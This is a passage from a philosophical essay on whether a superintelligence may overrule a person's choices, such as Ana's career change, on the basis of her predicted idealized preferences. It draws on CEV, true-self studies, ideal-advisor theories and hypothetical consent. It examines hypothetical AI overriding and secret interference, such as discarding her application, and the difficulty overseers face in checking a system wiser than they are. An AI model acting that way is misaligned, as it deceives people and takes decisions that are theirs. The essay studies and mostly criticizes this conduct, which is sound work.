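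"Different precautions" still means some precautions. Yudkowsky wanted the system to find it easier to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. (Later in the same paper, he says only that the finished arrangement might include this rule.) Such a rule might keep the superintelligence from steering Ana into some third career. It would protect her much less from being made to stay in her current one, because when only two careers are in question, preventing her from leaving is the same act as making her stay.

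He also wanted a young system to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess when people's volitions turn out to be too unpredictable or self-contradictory. This is a sensible precaution against error, but it doesn't protect someone like Ana, whose volition the machine can predict with confidence.

### What observers find in a true self

Mill suspected that people who judge what is good for others are consulting their own preferences. Psychologists have found something similar when they ask people to pick out a stranger's true self. Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, discusses the philosopher Joshua Knobe's example of Pierpont, an evangelical Christian who is attracted to men, believes that homosexuality is immoral, and wants to be rid of the attraction. Knobe hypothesized that where people locate Pierpont's true self depends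 on their own values, so those who approve of homosexuality will tend to find it in the attraction and those who disapprove will tend to find it in his faith.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested the idea more generally. They asked participants to imagine someone unlike them in almost every way whose behavior or beliefs had changed. Participants judged whether the change came from the person's true self, meaning the deepest and most essential part of him, or from a surface self learned from society and other people. In the first study, 130 participants more often saw the true self in changes for the better than in changes for the worse. In the second, 201 participants more often saw it in changes that agreed with their own political values.

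Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Each participant in the first study read about four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones, such as a change in preference between cats and dogs. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the good changes, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones to the true self. The contrast was sharp for alcoholism. When the change was for the better, 267 participants attributed it to the true self and 133 to the surface self. When it was for the worse, 139 chose the true self and 238 the surface self.

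In the second study, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that a person's true self had emerged after a change. Half of the changes went in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and half in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious.

| Direction of the change | Average rating by liberals (414 people) | Average rating by conservatives (218 people) |
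|---|---|---|
| Toward liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Toward conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives read the same descriptions, but their average ratings of the conservative changes differed by 1.74 points. Their average ratings of the liberal changes differed by only 0.54 points, perhaps because several of those changes, such as no longer vandalizing abortion clinics, would please most conservatives too.

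Lee and Feldman measured both effects by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the remaining variation in people's answers that an effect explains once the other effects are removed. When participants had to choose between the two selves, the effect of good and bad changes fell from 0.39 in the original study to 0.20, while the effect of politics rose from 0.04 to 0.35. Results also varied across items. In the item about a boss, more participants saw the true self in the change for the worse (233) than in the change for the better (180), although a separate rating scale gave the opposite result.

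These experiments differ from Ana's case. Participants knew almost nothing about the strangers except that they had changed, and some found the abrupt changes confusing. A friend or a ruler who knew more might rely less on his own values. The experiments also measured which changes participants attributed to a stranger's true self, but nobody knows which changes really came from it. If there is a fact about this, liberals and conservatives cannot both be right, but the results do not show who is wrong. Knobe suspects that the ordinary idea of a true self contains a judgment about which lives are worth living. If so, participants were evaluating the strangers' lives rather than misreading their minds.

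On either interpretation, a ruler who sincerely reports what he finds in Ana's true self is partly reporting his own values. This makes the fallibility ground more worrying, because a ruler could abuse the idea of a true self without bad faith. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014) reports five further experiments with a similar result. People's belief in a good true self affected their judgments about what someone valued, whether he was happy, and whether he had shown weakness of will. Anyone working out Ana's idealized preferences would need to make similar judgments. Someone who thinks medicine is the worthier life may find it easy to believe that she values it more deeply and that leaving it would show weakness of will.

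A machine trained on human judgments might inherit this tendency, depending on what its developers train it to predict. Suppose they show people thousands of life stories, ask which of each person's wishes is the deepest, and train the system to give the same answers. If it learns to do this perfectly, it will reproduce the pattern in the table. It will accurately predict what the raters would say about Ana, but not necessarily what Ana would want. More answers from the same raters would not help, because their errors are biased in the same direction and so do not cancel out.

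Yudkowsky's procedure instead starts from a model of Ana's own mind, so raters' opinions about doctors who compose do not enter into it directly. Such opinions may still enter indirectly, because the developers have to decide whether the results look sensible and may keep adjusting the procedure until they do. To check for this bias, the developers could give the system two matched cases, a doctor drawn to composing and a composer drawn to medicine, with equally strong evidence of how deep each wish goes. If the system concluded that medicine reflected the true self in both cases, they would have reason to suspect that it was ranking careers instead of modeling people. Premise 2 assumes that the superintelligence has no such bias, and we can keep that assumption.

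### When handing over a decision pays

A small model shows how much accuracy could be worth to Ana. Assume that her idealized self ranks one option highest, that getting this option is worth G to her, and that any other option is worth nothing. If she decides for herself, she picks the best option with probability q. If the superintelligence decides, it picks that option with probability p. Choosing for herself is also worth v to her, whatever she chooses. She can therefore expect qG + v if she decides and pG if she hands the decision over. Handing over is better when

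(p − q)G > v.

Suppose q is 0.7, p is 0.99 and G is 100. Before counting v, handing over is worth 99 and choosing for herself is worth 70, a difference of 29. If v is 20, choosing for herself is worth 90, so she does better to hand over. If v is 40, it is worth 110, so she does better to choose for herself.

If error is the only thing wrong with ruling people in the name of their true selves, v is zero, and the decision should go to whoever is more likely to be right. Given its accurate knowledge, that is the superintelligence. The same reasoning rules out the rulers Mill had in mind. If the majority is as likely to be wrong as right about Ana's life, p is 0.5, and letting the majority decide would leave her 20 worse off even with v at zero. Someone who objects to such rule only because rulers make mistakes can therefore condemn every government that Berlin attacked and still welcome the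 superintelligence.

Even a perfect superintelligence, with p equal to 1, could gain Ana only 30. If v, the value to her of choosing for herself, is higher than that, no improvement in its knowledge would make handing over worthwhile. Higher stakes can change the result. If G were 1,000, the gain would be 290, far more than a v of 40. The drinker's life is at stake in Arbital's example of the poisoned orange juice, which helps to explain why the example seems so easy.

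Advice also changes the comparison. Suppose the superintelligence honestly tells Ana what it knows, and this raises her chance of choosing the best option from 0.7 to 0.95. Taking the decision away from her would then gain only another 4 points. If she values choosing for herself at more than that, the superintelligence should advise her and leave the decision to her. Even if v is zero, 25 of the 29 points come from the advice. The 0.95 is invented, and a stubborn person might benefit less. But the better the superintelligence is at explaining what it knows, the less it can gain by forcing anyone.

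It is less clear what v should include. Choosing may bring satisfaction, and it may teach people to choose better, which is why one of the options in Fred's case was to let him make his own mistake. But suppose v is only the feeling of having made one's own choice. Ana could have that feeling if the superintelligence secretly discarded her application and she then decided to stay. Under the model, this secret interference would be better than an open prohibition, since she would stay either way and would keep v only if she did not know. Many people would think the secret interference at least as bad, so they must care about more than the feeling.

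If Ana has a right to decide about her career, then whether (p − q)G exceeds v does not settle who may decide. Counting this right as a very large addition to v would not capture it, because some value of G would outweigh any v. Suppose that Ana's neighbor follows politics closely and is much more likely than she is to pick the candidate she would favor on reflection. Election officials do not work out whether (p − q)G exceeds v before deciding which of them may fill in her ballot. Ana can ask her neighbor for advice and vote as he suggests, but the vote is hers. The inequality can still help her judge whether it would be wise to leave the choice about her career to the superintelligence.

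A right can give way in an emergency and still leave ordinary decisions to Ana, including the decision to hand over when the inequality is against doing so. This answers the objection that rights must be open to trade-offs because most of them give way when the stakes are high enough.

London and Heidari (2023) raise a related problem in *Beneficent Intelligence*. AI researchers often represent well-being with a utility function, which assumes that every aspect of a person's life fits on a single scale of value and that there is nothing wrong in itself with trading any aspect for another. They point out that some views derived from Kant reject this, because respect for people as ends in themselves requires that some of their interests not be traded for anything else. Their own model gives people a claim to a basic minimum in each of several separate areas of life, and it treats unjustified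 paternalism as one way an AI system can fail to assist someone. Anyone who sets v at zero and uses the inequality to choose the decision-maker has already assumed that Ana has no right to decide, though none of this proves that she has one.

### Motives, checks and definitions

Even if error and abuse were the only problems, accurate knowledge would not remove all of them. In the model, p is the probability that the superintelligence picks what Ana would want, not the probability that it knows what that is. Suppose it knows in 99% of cases but acts for her good in only 70% of those, and otherwise pursues its own aims, which never suit her. Then p is about 0.69, slightly worse than her own 0.7.

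Ana also has to decide whether to believe that p is 0.99. She can test some of the machine's predictions, such as what she will order for lunch or how she will vote. But success at these is weak evidence that it knows what she would want after improvements she has never undergone, because nobody can ask the fully informed Ana.

The closest thing to a direct test is to explain the conclusion to her and see whether she agrees. This works at short distance, but there the superintelligence has no need to override her. At medium distance the test could take years of education and argument, and at long distance she could not follow the conclusion at all. The claim to accuracy therefore gets harder to check as the distance grows, which is also when it would have to justify more.

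Yudkowsky proposes, as a general safety rule, that nobody should trust such a system until they see that it works better than they do. He adds that this rule is hard to follow when the system is meant to be wiser than the people checking it. Someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be glad that slavery was gone, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects something about humanity's future to horrify people today, however well things go. The Last Judge who inspects the predicted outcome therefore cannot treat horror as proof of a mistake. Approval is unreliable too, if people tend to find their own values in other people's true selves. A judge like the participants in those studies might judge an extrapolation by whether it flattered him, and so approve a faulty one or reject a correct one.

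This brings back part of Mill's argument. Mill worried that if people may coerce others whenever they are right, people who are wrong will claim the same permission. If Ana cannot tell an accurate superintelligence from an inaccurate one, or from a company or government that merely claims to have an accurate one, she has the same reason to resist a general rule that whoever knows her best may decide for her. A defender could answer that the superintelligence knows it is right, so it may act even if she cannot confirm this. If fallibility is the only objection, that answer is hard to fault as a defense of what this one machine does. But it gives Ana no reason to cooperate, and it gives a society deciding whether to build such a machine no way to know that it has built an accurate one.

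Somebody still has to define "idealized". Yudkowsky notes that calling a procedure an extrapolation of Fred's volition does not make it one, since someone could give that name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. There are many serious definitions, and p has a value only once the developers have chosen one. The superintelligence could be right 99% of the time about what Ana would want after a year of reflection and still be wrong about what she would want with full information and less fear of failure.

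Yudkowsky hoped to reduce the developers' influence by letting the procedure revise itself. They would need only a satisfactory initial definition, which the system would use to work out what definition people would prefer. He admitted that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, but he would accept this as long as the result was a good place to live. He also wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

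In one of his thought experiments, al-Qaeda programmers are skilled and cautious enough to build such a system, and he considers how they would advise him to build his. He expects they would want him to include the whole world, since they could not persuade him to include only Islam. But they would also want him to extrapolate to medium distance, because they believe this is far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam. An atheist might favor the same distance, believing it is far enough for everyone to give up religion. Both could sincerely call their preferred definition fair, and both would have chosen it partly because they expected it to agree with them.

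## Whether there is a fact about what a person would want on reflection

A forecast can be accurate only if there is something for it to match. The diamond is in box B whatever Fred believes, so anyone who looks inside can correct him. According to the reply from accuracy, Ana's idealized preference is likewise already there for a good enough mind to find. Some philosophers doubt that such a preference always exists. They argue that equally reasonable ways of informing the same person could leave her wanting different things, and that nothing about her makes one of those results the real one.

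### Ideal advisors

Theories of idealized preferences come mostly from the study of well-being, which asks what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces them to Mill's test, which says that one thing is better for a person than another if she prefers it when fully acquainted with both. Later philosophers developed this test into full-information accounts, on which medicine is better for Ana than music if she would prefer it once she knew the relevant facts and what living each life would be like. On these accounts, medicine is better for her because she would prefer it, and her preference isn't just evidence of a value that medicine has independently.

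In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes part of the appeal of these theories. If Ana's good had no connection with anything that moves her, it would be hard to say why she should take an interest in it.

Peter Railton's version, from 1986, makes the informed person an advisor:

1. Start with Ana as she is, with her present tastes, abilities and circumstances.
2. Imagine a counterpart of Ana who is fully and vividly informed about herself and her situation, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning.
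3. Ask what this counterpart would want the actual Ana to want, knowing that the actual Ana has to live the life in question.
4. Whatever the answer is, that is what is good for Ana.

The third step matters because what the counterpart wants for herself may be useless to Ana. A counterpart who already knows everything about harmony would not want to take a beginner's course in it, but she might well want Ana to take one.

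Arbital lists ideal-advisor theories such as Railton's among the closest academic ancestors of extrapolated volition. It also holds that the result of extrapolating a person is fixed at any given moment, just as the number of apples on a table is fixed even if nobody has counted them. This is true once someone has completely specified the procedure. But people who carefully count the same apples get the same number because counting is a single procedure, and it is less clear that anything about Ana determines a single procedure for extrapolating her.

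### One judge for many lives

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices that would change what the chooser values, such as between a life in the arts and a life in business. Ana's choice is of this kind. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, contrasts such choices with choosing an ice cream flavor. A person who eats licorice ice cream ends up with the same tastes she would have had if she had chosen peach. But someone deciding between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to keep. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that it might have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

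Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reached a similar conclusion and called the approach "unworkable". *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of his argument by the blogger Gwern, presents it as a series of alternatives. The first is an advisor who does not live the possible lives, and so may miss what only living them reveals. An advisor who lives them one after another, remembering each, does not live them as Ana would, because she would become a composer with no memory of another life's forty years in medicine. If the advisor instead forgets each life before starting the next and regains all the memories at the end, it has a collection of verdicts from different selves, and they may disagree.

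According to Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), the trouble is that the limits removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana may care so urgently about composing because she has perhaps thirty working years left and doesn't know whether she is any good. An advisor who has lived a thousand lives and heard all her future music has no such urgency.

There are several replies. Norlin notes that Rosati never quite shows that such an advisor is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Full information could also mean everything that Ana herself could know, which would keep the advisor recognizably human. In one of the published replies that Gwern collects, Anton Tupa argues that an advisor can judge a life without adopting its point of view, because he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important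 sense. In another, Stephen Campbell has the advisor compare lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Gwern himself complains that the critics imagine an advisor with human limits, whereas what would overwhelm a person need not overwhelm a sufficiently powerful mind.

The last reply is a good answer to the worry that nobody could keep so many lives in mind, since a superintelligence could presumably know exactly what a composer's satisfaction and a doctor's satisfaction are like. But the critics also ask whose preference decides between them, and a larger memory doesn't help with that. If the superintelligence uses its own preference, it is no longer reporting Ana's. If it uses Ana's, it has to choose between the Ana who has absorbed the doctor's life and the Ana who has absorbed the composer's, and the two may disagree. Norlin's more modest definition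 avoids the inhuman advisor, but what Ana can come to know may depend on who teaches her and where they start.

Rosati also argues that a person might not care what her advisor wants for her. For example, a blunt person's advisor needs empathy to understand how the person's remarks hurt her friends. If the blunt person has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to a related argument of Rosati's by counting people's ideals as part of what motivates them now. If the blunt person wishes she were kinder, the empathetic advisor's wishes reflect something that already motivates her. This reply is plausible for people whose ideals are definite,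 but Ana admires both devoted doctors and people who risk everything for their art.

### The watch that needs no battery

In a 2005 article, *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch raised a more basic problem, which Sobel sets out and answers in his 2009 paper. People who want to know the time have good reason to keep their watch's battery charged, because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the time were instead whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and they would have no reason to charge the battery. Enoch thinks full-information accounts are like the second case. On these accounts, a person's preferences make things good for her, so there is no obvious reason to improve the preferences before using them to determine what is good for her.

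This creates a difficulty for the superintelligence's defenders, who say that it holds Ana to her own standard, not someone else's. If there is an independent fact about which career is better for her, informing her is a way to detect it, and it makes sense to inform her as well as possible. But then the superintelligence is enforcing that fact, and what she would want is only evidence for it. If there is no independent fact, the superintelligence can still claim to speak for Ana, but it needs another reason to consult the informed Ana rather than the actual one.

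Sobel answers that information gives a person a more accurate understanding of what she is choosing. His example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils whichever comes first. They have no favorite flavor in mind for her and only want her to react to what each ice cream is really like. Enoch responded further in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

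Sobel's answer seems right for mistakes of fact. If Ana wants to attend the conservatory because she wrongly thinks it teaches opera, she is reacting to a place that doesn't exist. The answer applies less well to other changes Yudkowsky includes, such as removing hatred or strengthening self-control, because a person can understand her options perfectly and still hate someone. The tasting test also depends on the person having a stable liking, which tasting the options in a bad order might obscure. But a different order might change what Ana likes.

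### Two answers about Ana

Suppose the superintelligence runs its model of Ana twice. In the first run, it tells her about the patients she would save over the next twenty years, then plays her the music she would write if she left. She hears the music as the work of someone who walked away from those people, and she stays. In the second run, it plays the music first. She recognizes it as what she has been trying to do all her life, and when she hears about the patients, she thinks that other doctors could treat many of them, and she leaves. She learns the same facts in both runs, makes no error in either, and each time ends up approving of how she reached her decision.

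David Velleman raised this kind of problem in 1988 against Richard Brandt, who had defined a person's good by the desires that would survive vivid exposure to the facts. The same facts can be presented in words or in pictures, which may move a person differently, and requiring the exposure to be vivid doesn't determine which to use.

More reflection may not resolve the disagreement. Ana's leaning might be scored from 0 to 100, starting at 50, with a final score above 50 meaning that she stays. Whichever account she hears first moves her 30 points toward its side. The other then moves her only 15 points back, because she interprets it in light of what she has already heard. If she hears about the patients first, she goes to 80 and then to 65. If she hears the music first, she goes to 20 and then to 35. If she keeps hearing the two accounts alternately, and each hearing moves her half as far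 as the one before, she settles at 70 in the first case and 30 in the second, so whether she stays still depends on which account she heard first.

The numbers are invented, and others would give a different result. If the later account always moved Ana as far as the earlier one, she would end at 50 in either order. A decisive fact would also make the order irrelevant. For example, if the conservatory had closed, she would presumably stay either way. Whether a person's reflection leads to a single answer is a fact about her mind and the decision she faces, and a better observer can discover that it doesn't. In this version of Ana's case, an accurate superintelligence knows that her answer depends on which account she hears first.

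Its defenders might suggest running the model with the facts in every possible order and taking the more common answer. Suppose Ana stays in 80% of the runs. If 80% of careful searches had pointed to box B, that would be good evidence that the diamond was there. It is harder to say what Ana's 80% is evidence of, apart from the runs themselves. The figure also depends on how someone chooses the runs. Suppose there are 10,000 relevant facts about patients and 200 about music. If each run opens with a fact drawn at random, about 98% of the runs will open with a fact about patients. If a programmer instead flips a coin to choose the opening subject, about half will.

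A second suggestion is to let Ana decide which order counts. Arbital proposes something close to this when it says the procedure should respect the conditions people would themselves endorse for telling valid arguments from "arguments that merely change our minds". If these are the conditions Ana endorses now, she may have no opinion about the order, or she may endorse something foolish, such as never listening to her sister. If they are the conditions she would endorse after reflection, someone must first decide how she is to reflect. Her approval afterwards is also a weak test, since the process itself may have produced it.

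### Spread, muddle and open options

Yudkowsky expected that extrapolation would not always give a single result. Besides distance, he proposed two other measures, spread and muddle, and described all three as ad hoc. Spread is high when a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable or too complex to compute. For example, someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because the outcome depends on a random quantum event or on a fact that nobody knows yet. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't get one.

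Ana's preferences might be muddled as well as spread, in that she might always regret giving up music if she stayed with her patients, and always regret leaving them if she didn't.

Better knowledge reduces spread only when the cause is ignorance or a shortage of computing power. It cannot make a random event predictable. It also cannot remove the kind of spread in Ana's two runs, because the superintelligence already knows exactly how each of them ends. Yudkowsky also saw that asking what people would want if they were "more the people we wished we were" could either reduce spread or increase it. A person who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer, which would settle the matter. But if he is unsure what kind of person to become, that can make many of his other decisions uncertain too.

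His rule is that where humankind's course is not predictable, CEV should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". He wrote this about humankind as a whole. If the superintelligence applied the rule to Ana, it would have to wait for her to choose. It could neither forbid her to leave nor lose her application, since either would close one of her options.

The rule is attractive, but it depends on the system detecting the spread in the answers. A procedure that always tells Ana about the patients first will always give the answer that she stays, and so will show no spread. The developers would find the second answer only if they deliberately varied the procedure. Options can also close on their own. The conservatory may have an age limit, and the hospital will not hold Ana's job forever. To keep both careers available, the superintelligence might have to intervene with both institutions,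 and then it would no longer be leaving her alone.

### Choices that partly make the chooser

Ana's two answers so far have come from two ways of informing her, but some philosophers think that certain choices would remain open even if there were only one way. Ruth Chang argues that in a hard choice neither option is better overall, yet the two are not equal, because a small improvement to one would not decide the choice. For example, a slightly higher salary at the hospital would not end Ana's difficulty. Chang holds that a person in this position can give herself a new reason for one option by committing to it.

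If Chang is right, a prediction of what Ana would do on reflection may be correct without identifying any reason she already has. The reflective Ana in the model commits herself to medicine, and from then on she has a special reason to be a doctor. The actual Ana has instead committed herself to composing, so if commitments create reasons, her new reason favors leaving.

On Chang's view, a commitment can add a reason only where the other reasons leave the matter open, so stubbornly committing to a decision doesn't always make it correct. Committing to poisoned juice, for example, can't make it a good drink. The superintelligence could therefore still tell Ana that her choice is not a hard one, because the reasons she already has, which she has overlooked, clearly favor medicine. Knowing that a model of her would choose medicine wouldn't be enough to establish this, because the model might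 choose it either by finding that it is better or by committing to it.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses a different obstacle. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. In Paul's best-known example, someone deciding whether to have a child can't work out in advance what it will be like for her, and by the time she finds out, her priorities will have changed. Changing vocations may have the same two effects.

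A superintelligence might solve the first half of this problem, since it could know what composing would be like for Ana even though she can't, but the second half would remain. Suppose it finds that Ana would be glad to have become a composer and would also be glad to have stayed a doctor, because each life would teach her to value what that life contains. It could predict both reactions perfectly and still have no basis in them for preferring one life. Her present values might settle the choice if they were definite enough, but she is undecided partly because they aren't.

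A defender could object that this exaggerates how much people change. Most doctors who become composers presumably go on loving their children and hating pain. That is true, so a machine can know a good deal about what any future Ana would want, but her choice of career is among the things that might change.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor that talks to Ana also influences her. Suppose she trusts the superintelligence so much that she will stay if it says she would stay on reflection, and leave if it says she would leave. Either announcement will turn out to be correct. If its developers score it by comparing its announcements with what people do, it will get full marks whichever one it makes, but its accuracy would show only that Ana believes it.

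The developers could keep the forecast sealed until Ana had decided, or extrapolate a model of her as she was before the machine spoke to her. Arbital's theory supports the second approach. Under that theory, a pill that changes what someone thinks is right does not change what is right for her, because that depends on her actual mind, not the one the pill would give her. By the same reasoning, the superintelligence cannot make it right for Ana to stay by persuading her to want to. This protects her if her present mind leads to one answer, but if it leads to two, the machine could push her toward either and truthfully say that it was helping her reach her own conclusion.

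This also makes honest advice harder. The superintelligence was supposed to tell Ana what it knows without choosing its words for their effect, but it has to start somewhere, and it knows that if it starts with the patients, she will stay. Picking the order at random would avoid steering her but would leave her career to chance. It may be better to first tell her that the order matters, describe how each of the two runs ends, and ask how she wants to proceed. Even this opening will have some effect on her that the superintelligence knows in advance.

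*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that nobody has found a sound way to tell guidance from manipulation. People ordinarily say that someone has been manipulated when the causes of her action lead back to another person's will instead of her own. According to the essay, this treats the will as something without causes. The better a system understands a person, the less it can think of her in that way, because it sees that even her deepest wishes come from her biology and surroundings. The essay considers several ways of defining manipulation more exactly:

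- *Any change in a person's values, compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.* This would discourage plain information, since true facts also change what people want.
- *Pushing a person away from what she would conclude after ideal reflection.* The essay takes this seriously but doubts that reflection always has a well-defined result. For Ana it has two, so any push away from one is a push toward the other.
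- *Aiming at what the person ends up wanting.* An AI without such aims could not explain anything difficult, because a good teacher has to care whether the student understands, and what people believe affects what they want.

A reader of the essay replied that a usable definition probably exists. Capable minds split large problems into smaller ones, and they could not solve anything if the parts working on different problems kept overwriting one another's goals. The reader concluded that there must be some way for one process to help another without taking it over. This is a reason to keep looking for a definition, but it does not yet give the superintelligence a rule to follow with Ana.

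The missing definition matters most for conversation. We can condemn the lost application without it, because that case is simple deception. But suppose informing Ana differs from steering her only in whether she reaches the conclusion she would have reached on reflection. If reflection could have led her to either conclusion, that difference disappears.

### What current systems can predict

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well AI predicts individual people's answers. They used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a large language model and had it answer further questions as that person would. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, the model matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the same people answered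 again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as the participants themselves.

A larger set of tests by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) was less encouraging. They studied digital twins, which are language models that were each given one person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. The personal data helped the twins reflect how people differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answers.

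These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can match most of a person's survey answers by predicting the most common answers among people like her, but a correlation measures only how well it predicts differences between people. Knowing Ana requires predicting how she differs from other doctors. Both studies used models that have since been surpassed, so they provide little evidence about how far prediction could go.

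Also, Park and Peng and their colleagues compared predictions with what people actually said, not with their idealized preferences. A twin that gave the answer its human would reach only after a year of careful thought would have lost marks. A high score therefore shows that a system can predict the actual self. If people change about one survey answer in five within two weeks without anyone trying to persuade them, as the 81% figure suggests, some of their answers may not express a settled preference, and a perfect predictor of their next answer would be predicting partly noise.

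Testing forecasts of idealized preferences would require changing people's conditions and then seeing what they want. Researchers could recruit doctors who are thinking of leaving medicine and record the system's forecast of what each will want after six months of trying another career and talking to people who have made the same move. The forecasts would stay sealed so that they could not influence anyone. The researchers could also randomly vary whether participants hear first about what they would give up or what they would gain. A good system would have to predict each person's answer and whose answers the order would affect.

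Such an experiment would test only short extrapolations, not the one to a fully informed Ana. Each doctor could go through only one of the two orders, so the researchers would have to compare groups to check the claim about the other order. They would also have decided for themselves that six months of trial and conversation counts as an improvement. Still, if a system's forecasts failed in this experiment, we would have little reason to trust its forecasts about conditions that nobody can create.

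### Clear cases and open ones

People can have idealized preferences even if their informed selves disagree in some cases. A reader of Gwern's summary compares the problem with baldness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men are plainly bald. Similarly, if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, those two lives may have no ranking for her, though many other pairs do. A person who wants orange juice and is about to drink poison would refuse the poison however anyone informed her, as long as they did not just rewire her brain. In such cases there is a fact about what she would want, and the superintelligence's accuracy matters as much as its defenders say.

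The boundary is not sharp, and someone has to decide which procedures are reasonable enough to count. But that decision matters less when the procedures agree. The developers can disagree about whether Ana should reflect for a month or a year, alone or with friends, and still get the same answer about the poison. A sensible requirement would therefore be that the superintelligence vary the conditions widely and claim to know what someone would want only if the result hardly changes. It would then often have to say that it knows of no single answer, even about people it understands completely.

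If Ana would stay in medicine in some runs and leave in others, it is false that a fully informed Ana would stay. A superintelligence that kept her in medicine would be choosing between two results that her own reflection leaves open, so it could not claim to be only holding her to her own conclusion. But if she would stay in every run, whatever order she considered things in and however long she thought, then there is a fact about what she would want, and the superintelligence knows it. Anyone who still objects to its keeping her there needs a different reason.

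## The difference between what a person would choose and what they have chosen

One such reason is that Ana has not chosen to stay. The superintelligence can truthfully say that she would choose to stay if she were fully informed, and its defenders want to treat this as her permission. This relies on hypothetical consent, which is consent a person would give under stated conditions but has not given.

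A doctor who gives blood to an unconscious patient may defend the decision by saying that the patient would have agreed if she had been awake. But if a patient is awake and refuses the blood, few people would accept the defense that she would have agreed if she had known more medicine. Both claims could be true, so something other than truth must make the first a better defense.

### Why a hypothetical contract does not bind

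The best-known objection to hypothetical agreement comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin who wrote *Paternalism*). In 1975 he criticized John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice as the ones people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is not a weaker kind of contract, because it is no contract at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out the same objection for consent:

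1. Consent makes an act permissible because the person who gives it is using a power, such as an owner's power to lend her car.
2. A power has no effect until its holder uses it.
3. Someone who would consent under other conditions has not used hers.
4. So the fact that she would consent does not give the permission that her consent would have given.

He compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person. The argument gives a more exact basis for Berlin's charge of impersonation, and it doesn't rely on error. Step 3 is true of Ana however well the superintelligence predicts her choice.

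Another objection is that hypothetical consent is idle. Suppose the unconscious patient would accept blood because she wants to live and see her children grow up. Those reasons already count in favor of giving her the blood, whether or not anyone asks what she would say. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain reasons.
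3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons.
5. So the fact that she would consent does no work in justifying it.

If this is right, the superintelligence should stop talking about what Ana would choose and argue directly from whatever would make her choose it. But Enoch accepts the argument only as far as step 4. He points out that solubility depends on different physical structures in different substances but can still be the best explanation of what happens in a living cell. Similarly, the patient might agree because she fears death, obeys doctors blindly, or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in each case, the doctor needs to know only that she would agree, not why.

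### Consent and deep commitments

Enoch answers Dworkin's objection by asking what actual consent is for, since a substitute is acceptable if it serves the same purpose. One purpose is to keep what happens to a person in line with the commitments that make her who she is. He compares two unconscious patients who would have refused a transfusion, a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it and a man terrified of needles. He thinks that a doctor may treat the frightened man, but that treating the believer is at least more troubling. The man may regard his fear as something to get over, but the believer wants to have her desire to refuse and to act on it. Treating her is therefore an attack on her self.

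His reply to Dworkin can also take the form of an argument:

1. Consent matters partly because it keeps others from treating a person against her deep commitments.
2. What she would agree to, under conditions that bring out those commitments and filter out desires she does not identify with, can show which treatment fits them.
3. So where consent matters for this reason, hypothetical consent can do some of its work.

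Enoch does not extend this to cases where consent matters because the decision is the person's own to make. In those cases, he agrees with Dworkin.

The conditions in premise 2 also differ from the superintelligence's. Enoch considers and rejects asking what the two patients would want if they were rational. Even if being rational would make the believer lose her faith, just as it would make the man lose his fear, treating her still seems worse than treating him. Likewise, a machine might correctly predict that a fully informed believer would accept the blood, but this would not show that the blood fits the commitments she has.

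To use this argument on Ana, the superintelligence would have to show that her wish to leave resembles the fear of needles, not just that she would stay if fully informed. That could be true if, for example, she lost a patient last winter and is leaving to escape the memory, a motive she herself despises. But if she is glad that she wants to compose, and would not want to lose the wish, the argument from deep commitments supports letting her go.

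### Three patients

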